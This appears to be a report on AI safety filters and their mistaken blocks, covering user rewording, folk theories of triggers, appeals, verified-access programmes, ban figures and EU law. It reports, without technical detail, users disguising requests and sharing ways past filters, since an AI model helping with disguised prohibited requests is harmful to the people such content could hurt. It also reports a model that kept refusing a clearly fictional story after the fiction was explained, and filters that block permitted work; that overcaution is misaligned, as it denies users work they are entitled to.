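A user who rewords a blocked request may be repairing it, by making a permitted request clearer or narrower, or evading the filter, by disguising a request for prohibited content. For example, a developer might ask for help with a flaw in a shop's login page and include working attack code. After the block, she removes the attack code and asks only how to fix the flaw. Someone who wants the attack itself might also reword the request to sound defensive.

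The input looks much the same in both cases, with a blocked request followed by a milder one on the same subject, and an input filter can't verify who is writing or why. An output filter has better evidence because the developer's new request produces a repair, while successful evasion produces attack instructions, although an attacker may try to disguise those too.

OpenAI tells users whose content can't be shown to try again, if the request is allowed, "with a narrower scope" and only the context they need. For cybersecurity, this means focusing on defence and leaving out unnecessary exploit details, and for biology, leaving out unnecessary procedures. Publishing this advice does little to help attackers, because anyone who follows it is asking for a less dangerous answer. OpenAI adds that changing the wording "does not change whether a request is allowed".

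Claude Code's error message also suggests ways to continue. ClawdBytes' *Claude Code's Phantom Policy Blocks Are Frustrating Developers* (2026) describes a block that appeared when someone tried to view the help text of a browser-settings script. The suggested options were to edit the last message, start a new session or switch to an older Sonnet model.

Vaughan recommends that Codex users report mistaken blocks and reword requests that sound related to security. He suggests that people who often do security work apply for verified access instead of contesting each block. Repeated attempts can look suspicious, and OpenAI acknowledges that the monitoring behind its temporary access limits sometimes flags legitimate security work. An honest user who tries ten versions of a request could therefore have less access than one who stops after the first.

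Clarifying a harmless request doesn't always work. In *I used to love Claude*, Grush (2026) describes planning a story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on religious history. Claude refused to help, and kept refusing after he explained that it was fiction. He then entered the same prompts in a new conversation and got what he wanted. This is one person's experience, and it involved a refusal by the model rather than a block by a filter. But a user in his position could easily conclude that trying again works better than explaining.

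### Guessing what set off the filter

Researchers use the term "folk theories" for people's informal explanations of how an automated system works. A user who isn't told why a response was blocked has to guess the reason from whatever stands out in the request, which is often a single alarming word.

*Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (2026) lists words that appear in developers' reports of false positives, including "secrets", "token" and "sync". After Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026, developers blamed "security", "vulnerable", "unsafe" and "hook", according to *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*. Some of these guesses may be partly right.

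Users can mistakenly blame a word for blocks just because it is common in their requests. Suppose a programmer sends 1,000 requests, 600 of which contain "token", and a filter blocks 2% of them whether or not they contain that word. The programmer sees 20 blocked requests, 12 of which contain "token". The filter has blocked 12 of the 600 requests with the word and 8 of the 400 without it, which is 2% both times. Most users don't keep a record of the requests that went through, so they can't make this comparison.

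The trigger may also be elsewhere in the conversation. *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"*, an independent troubleshooting page, argues that rewording didn't help during a wave of false positives in June 2026, and that once a session had triggered a block, even "hi" could trigger another. The page offers little evidence beyond user reports, but its explanation fits Anthropic's statement that its filters recheck earlier messages.

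Users' theories can contradict each other. Grush suspected that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards across several models to satisfy the US government. He had the fewest problems with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but programmers on Cursor's forum considered Opus 4.7 much stricter than 4.6. Both accounts could be accurate, since Grush was mostly writing about fiction and religion and the programmers were editing code.

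A user's theory about what triggers the filter can also become too broad to be useful. One AI Studio user concluded that the filter reacted to negative emotions, excessive happiness, medicine, blood, psychology and some non-sexual romance, and later added tears of happiness. Almost any blocked scene would seem to confirm this theory, and a writer who avoided everything on the list would have few subjects left.

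Avoiding suspected triggers is sometimes impossible and can make the work worse. Rust programmers must write "unsafe" to mark certain parts of their code, so they can't drop the word. A developer who avoids mentioning vulnerabilities may get a code review that misses them. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), comedians complained that chatbots' safety filters kept them from exploring offensive or difficult material that they would normally edit themselves.

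People may also hold back personal information. A participant interviewed by Tang and colleagues told a chatbot that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and it replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He no longer felt that the chatbot was on his side and wasn't sure how "they" would use what he had said. The study didn't measure whether people disclosed less afterwards, but his account suggests why they might.

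### Hidden rules and coded words on social media

Social media users have had longer than AI users to develop theories about automated moderation. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024) surveyed 627 people in the UK who had posted on TikTok. About 13% reported that TikTok had removed something they posted, and 14% believed it had suppressed their content, for example by showing a video to very few people. Users can't easily confirm suppression, because a suppressed video looks the same as an unpopular one.

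People's beliefs about moderation often didn't match their own experience of it. Nonbinary respondents were more likely than men to think that TikTok's algorithm censored posts about social justice, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they posted such content or reported its removal or suppression. Their beliefs may have come from others' stories or from discrimination elsewhere. The groups were small, with only 24 nonbinary respondents, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference in removals.

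Chatbot users could also avoid a word without ever having been blocked, because they read in a forum that it causes blocks. No comparable survey of chatbot users has tested this.

Some TikTok users use coded words, known as algospeak, in place of words they think the platform will penalise. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) describes algospeak as a way for people whose income can depend on reaching an audience to respond to excessive moderation. TikTok's creator fund was open only to accounts with at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views.

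Coded language that gets past a filter can still be misunderstood. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested seven language models on 700 examples of COVID-19 misinformation disguised to different degrees. Heavier disguise made the text harder for the models to detect and to understand. Because the test used models instead of people, its results may apply more directly to chatbots than to TikTok. A user who disguises a harmless question risks a worse answer, since the model has to work out what the question means.

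### Do false positives teach people to evade filters?

The logs give this claim some support. After a refusal, people more often resend requests and try to break through the model's limits. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found Reddit users asking for and sharing ways around the filters on companion chatbots, mostly to get sexual role-play. Many of them, however, wanted content that the filters were meant to block, so their posts show how evasion spreads but don't show that false positives cause it.

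Deshmukh and colleagues found that in 83% of the groups of related story requests that included a jailbreak attempt, the first attempt came in the opening request. Most people who tried to get around the model's limits therefore seem to have planned to from the start, rather than in response to a block.

That figure probably understates how often refusals lead to evasion. The researchers grouped requests only if their wording overlapped heavily, so a thoroughly rewritten version of a refused request could start a new group and count as a first attempt. A user could also have learned the method after an earlier request for a different story was refused.

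None of this evidence shows what an ordinary person learns from a mistaken block. To find out, a company could take the comparison described earlier, between people a filter blocked by chance and people it didn't, and limit it to harmless requests. Reviewers who didn't know who had been blocked would then read samples of the requests both groups sent over the next few months. If the blocked group more often disguised questions it could have asked plainly, people would be learning from mistaken blocks to evade the filter. More precise questions, without more disguise, would mean they had learned to clarify their requests.

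### Do blocks drive people to less guarded products?

Some users say they leave. One daily AI Studio user reported "abandoning it completely" and moving projects to competitors, and another immediately asked for recommendations. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found that users who thought a companion app had tightened its filters often recommended alternatives with looser moderation. On Cursor's forum, someone advised a blocked programmer to choose a provider with a different view of safety.

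But people who switch don't always choose a less guarded product. The alternatives suggested to Cursor users included another Claude model and products from OpenAI and Google, all of which have safeguards. One person Tang and colleagues interviewed moved from ChatGPT to Gemini after refusals and still found that it "couldn't go as deep" as she wanted. These people were looking for a product that would handle their request, and that product could have differed only in the mistakes its safeguards made.

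Filters are also rarely the only complaint. An AI Studio user who warned that Google was losing customers complained about the stricter filter, quota errors, the removal of a favourite model and a delayed subscription plan. In the TikTok survey, only one former user gave excessive moderation as a reason for leaving. But just 3% of respondents had left TikTok, and the survey screened people for TikTok use, so it probably missed most people who had quit.

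Anthropic could test the claim by comparing how use of Claude changed among biologists and among people in other fields after it changed its biology filter on 7 August 2026. If the old filter had driven biologists away, their use should have risen more than other people's after fallbacks fell by about 85%. To find out whether biologists had gone to less guarded products in the meantime, researchers would also need records of the same people's use of several services, which no single AI company has.

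## Can a mistaken block be reversed?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to restore an answer that a filter stopped by mistake. Users can send feedback about the block, or appeal if the company has restricted their account. People in some professions can also apply for verified access, which loosens the filter for their future work.

When a filter stops an answer midstream, the model normally stops writing too, so there is no complete answer to restore, as there is when a social platform wrongly removes a post. A company could put a retracted passage back on the screen and let the model continue from there, but in practice the user has to ask again and will probably get a differently worded answer.

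### Feedback on one answer

OpenAI suggests reporting a mistaken block with the thumbs-down button, where a product has one. The company uses this feedback to improve its systems and doesn't offer to review the individual answer. If a filter keeps blocking a clearly harmless request, the user can contact support. OpenAI asks for the exact wording of the notice, the model, the time and time zone, the request ID if there is one, and a short description of the task with sensitive details removed. Someone who has already closed the notice may not have much of this information. OpenAI sets no deadline for its reply.

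Some security professionals can ask for a review of a particular block. In a September email, Anthropic (2026) told members of its verification programme that they could report suspected false positives through a form, and that staff would "review the specific block". Members first have to check that they are using the right account and that their approval covers the work. Anthropic says in the email that reports help refine the safeguards, but doesn't say that a successful report will produce the missing answer.

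Even when a company fixes a filter, the fix can come long after the user needed the answer. Anthropic took 59 days from Fable 5's launch to release the biology filter that cut fallbacks by about 85%. Google AI Studio users were still reporting erased answers four months after they first complained.

### Getting access back

A user who is flagged repeatedly can lose access to a model or a whole account. For cybersecurity flags, OpenAI limits access for seven days and tells customers to contact support if they think the limit is a mistake and need access sooner. An appeal is useful only if it succeeds within that week, and OpenAI doesn't say how quickly support will decide. A security firm with a three-day contract could lose the job before the limit expires.

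If an organisation repeatedly sends biology or chemistry requests that OpenAI's classifier rates as high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue beyond a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to GPT-5.

OpenAI can also block a single user of another company's product by that user's identifier, but says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". If OpenAI mistakenly blocked a chemistry student using a tutoring app, the student might be unable to regain access, even if the app's developer took the student's side. OpenAI tells developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts.

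People with their own OpenAI accounts can appeal a restriction by email or through support, and OpenAI promises in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) to reverse the restriction if the appeal succeeds. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers most of 2024, states that a human reviews appeals against account terminations. Neither document sets a deadline. OpenAI also warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process, for example by submitting plainly unfounded complaints.

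Users banned by Anthropic can log in and fill out an appeal form, and the company's Safeguards team then investigates. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* gives no deadline and says replies are taking longer than usual after a recent launch. Users can also contest a warning by email before it leads to a ban. If Anthropic has put a whole organisation on hold, a member whose own account is in good standing can request a review.

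Banned users can still export their data, though Anthropic may restrict what they receive, depending on the violation. An export could save earlier conversations, but it can't complete an interrupted response with text the model never generated.

### Verified access for professionals

Verified access deals with a problem that appeals can't solve. A filter may block a security researcher as the company intended, because the same request from a stranger could be dangerous. There is no mistake for an appeal to correct, but the company can apply a looser filter once it knows who is asking.

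When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, it acknowledged that restrictions had "historically created friction for good-faith work". The programme now has two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and Red requires separate approval. Approval is specific to the person or service, the model, the product, and the workspace or project, so a researcher approved for one product may still encounter the ordinary filter in another. OpenAI also has a special access programme for life sciences customers who need a less restricted version of its services.

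Anthropic publishes more detail about its own scheme. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the scheme has had three tiers since October:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, but currently longer |
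| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None |

Anthropic decides on applications, and it reviews those for the highest tier with the US government. Individuals need a paid plan and government photo identification, and they may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also meet security requirements, such as replacing the keys their software uses to reach Claude at least every seven days. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data to watch for misuse, but some customers with an existing exemption can join without agreeing to this.

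Anthropic may still refuse an honest applicant. An earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* listed possible reasons, including the country's legal environment, the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over its access, and a customer base of mainly military, intelligence or police agencies. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

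Anthropic warns that approved members may still be blocked on permitted work. The programme loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a member who asks about a toxin still faces the biology filter. It covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable, so a security worker blocked on Fable has to ask again on another model.

Biologists waited longer for a similar option. In August, Anthropic promised to develop trusted access for researchers whose work still triggered fallbacks on Fable 5. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now offers professionals versions of Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards.

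These schemes suit people whose work a company can check. A penetration testing firm can show accreditation or a public record of vulnerabilities it has found. A novelist who needs to write a believable poisoning scene has no equivalent credential, and neither programme is meant for fiction. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme also excludes anyone on the free plan.

### What Anthropic's appeal figures show

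Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. The 2025 edition lists 690,000 for the first half of 2025. The table compares the latest figures with those for the second half of 2025. That period's ban count comes from Anthropic's January 2026 update, and the appeal figures from No AI Lockout, a campaign site that reproduces Anthropic's data.

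| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals per appeal | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals per ban | 0.12% | 0.37% |

The 42,000 reversals amount to more than one in ten appeals but fewer than one in 250 bans, so Anthropic's apparent rate of mistaken bans depends heavily on which total is used.

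The error rate is unknown because nobody reviewed the roughly 11 million bans that drew no appeal. If every wrongly banned user appealed and Anthropic judged every appeal correctly, the rate would be 0.37%, or 42,000 accounts. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned just as often as those who did, it would be 10.6%, or about 1.2 million accounts. It could be higher still if Anthropic rejected many valid appeals.

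People who appeal are probably not typical of all banned users. A user with a paid subscription and a year of saved work has a strong reason to fill out the form. Someone running hundreds of throwaway accounts may not bother, which would make the reversal rate among appeals higher than the error rate among all bans. But a wrongly banned casual user may move to another chatbot instead of appealing, and some people who did break the rules will appeal anyway because they have nothing to lose. To estimate the error rate, Anthropic would have to review a random sample of all bans, including those without an appeal.

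The rise from 3.3% to 10.6% is also ambiguous. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse a ban. The company also bans accounts for reasons unrelated to what users asked Claude, such as signing up from an unsupported country, and the totals don't separate these reasons. A change in the mix of reasons could have raised the reversal rate even if every kind of ban was as accurate as before.

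OpenAI publishes its European Union figures in spreadsheets. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that OpenAI records some warnings as suspensions of service. Dividing successful complaints by all recorded suspensions would therefore give too low a rate, because some users counted as suspended never lost access.

### Why a ban says little about a blocked answer

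A ban usually follows a pattern of behaviour, while a filter may stop an answer because of a few sentences. OpenAI's report for 2024 says that the individual violations behind an account termination are typically found through manual review. Manual review is too slow for a live output filter, which has to classify unfinished text. The filter could easily make more mistakes than account reviewers do, and a ban reversal rate wouldn't include them.

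People also have less reason to complain about a blocked answer than about a lost account. Losing an account can mean losing a subscription and access to old conversations. After losing one answer, most people will find it quicker to reword the question than to write to support. A low number of complaints about blocks would therefore be weak evidence that the blocks were correct.

A reviewer might also uphold a block on a harmless request because it fell within the safety margin. When Fable 5 launched, a student who complained about a blocked question on cell division could have been told that the filter was working as intended. Even a perfect appeals process would leave such blocks in place unless the company changed its policy.

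### Complaints under European law

Social media has much more appeal data, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives people in the EU a right to challenge platforms' moderation decisions. They can first complain to the platform, and can also take the dispute to a certified body outside the courts, whose decisions don't bind the platform.

Platforms reverse many content moderation decisions on appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users appealed. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports a higher rate for the second half of 2025, when very large platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a reported outcome.

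Reversal rates for individual services vary widely around the averages. YouTube reversed 9.6% of complaints, Google Shopping 90.3% and the fashion retailer SHEIN 93.5%. Rejected product listings and removed videos lead to different kinds of complaint, so these rates are not a reliable way to compare the accuracy of Google Shopping and YouTube. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints but reported no outcomes. None of these Google figures covers the Gemini chatbot.

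Very few disputes go further. In the same six months, people submitted 14,989 disputes to out-of-court bodies, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The bodies decided 7,770 disputes, and 85.5% went against the platform.

Much of that success may come from platforms not supplying the content in dispute. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of these bodies, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it made about 10,300 decisions. In 7,378 of them, the platform didn't supply the content, so the user won by default. Users won 88% of the time, including those defaults. When the centre could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases.

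The 59% figure combines different kinds of complaints. Many users wanted a platform to remove somebody else's post, which has no parallel in a blocked chatbot answer. When users wanted their own removed content back, the centre sided with them in 52% of the cases it could examine. The figure for suspended accounts was 35%, based on fewer than 150 decisions.

Winning a dispute may also change nothing. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues describe results from User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where two of them work. Platforms handled the content as User Rights recommended in 64.9% of cases, with TikTok close to 90% and Meta's platforms at about 13%. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide. That delay may be acceptable to a photographer who wants a picture restored, but a programmer who needs an answer the same day will have found another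 way by then.

Complaining also carries some risk, because the Act lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly file plainly unfounded complaints. Maynard counts about 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, roughly 1.5 million of them at YouTube.

### Does the Act cover text that a chatbot wrote?

The Act's duties depend on the kind of service. Hosting services, which store information for the users who provide it, must give reasons when they restrict it. Only online platforms, which are hosting services that also make users' information available to the public, must run a complaints system and take part in out-of-court dispute settlement. A chatbot's answer fits these definitions badly because the model writes it at the user's request.

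Hacker and colleagues made this objection in 2023, according to *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026). They added that a company can lose its status as a neutral host by promoting what users post, and that generating the text goes further than promoting it. Both companies' reports are consistent with a narrow reading. OpenAI's report for 2024 describes moderation of content that users provide, such as shared conversations. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the Act, and that the model's built-in protections, including classifiers that read prompts, also apply to aspects outside it.

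Lorente and Gardhouse accept that answers don't qualify, but they argue that ChatGPT is still a hosting service. Users provide prompts and implicitly ask OpenAI to store them, because a conversation can't continue without its earlier messages. The case is stronger for custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users build with their own instructions and files. Users can publish these for anyone to find, which makes ChatGPT resemble an online platform as well.

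If this argument is right, a user's protection depends on what OpenAI restricts:

| What OpenAI restricts | Duty to give reasons | Duty to hear a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| A custom GPT that a user has published | Probably applies | Probably applies |
| A prompt, through an input filter | Arguable, since the user wrote it | Doubtful, since prompts aren't public |
| An answer, through an output filter | Doubtful, since the model wrote it | Doubtful, for the same reason |

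The last two rows are harder to tell apart when a filter evaluates the question and answer together, as Anthropic's newer ones do. A user could argue that the company stopped the answer partly because of the prompt, and so restricted the service over something the user provided. The company could reply that a harmless prompt broke no rule and that the filter flagged only the model's words. That reply would leave people with harmless questions less protected than people whose prompts broke the rules.

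The European Commission settled part of ChatGPT's status on 31 August 2026, when it designated the service a very large online search engine, a category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million at the time. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a newer average of 185.6 million for the six months to the end of September.

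The designation doesn't by itself give users a right to complain about a blocked answer, because the Act imposes the complaints duty on online platforms, not on search engines. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, submit to independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Those risks include harm to fundamental rights, so an assessment could examine whether filters block too much lawful information. That might lead to a better filter, but it wouldn't give individual users a way to contest a block.

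It is also unclear how far the designation reaches beyond search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and doesn't appear to separate its functions. They argue that the ordinary chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess.

In its cover letter for 2025, OpenAI lists ChatGPT itself among the services it reports on, alongside search and custom GPTs, and says that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under the Act's complaints article. It doesn't say whether stopping an answer midstream is one of those decisions. A user who wanted an outside opinion would also need a dispute body that accepts cases about chatbots, and Appeals Centre Europe currently covers only social media.
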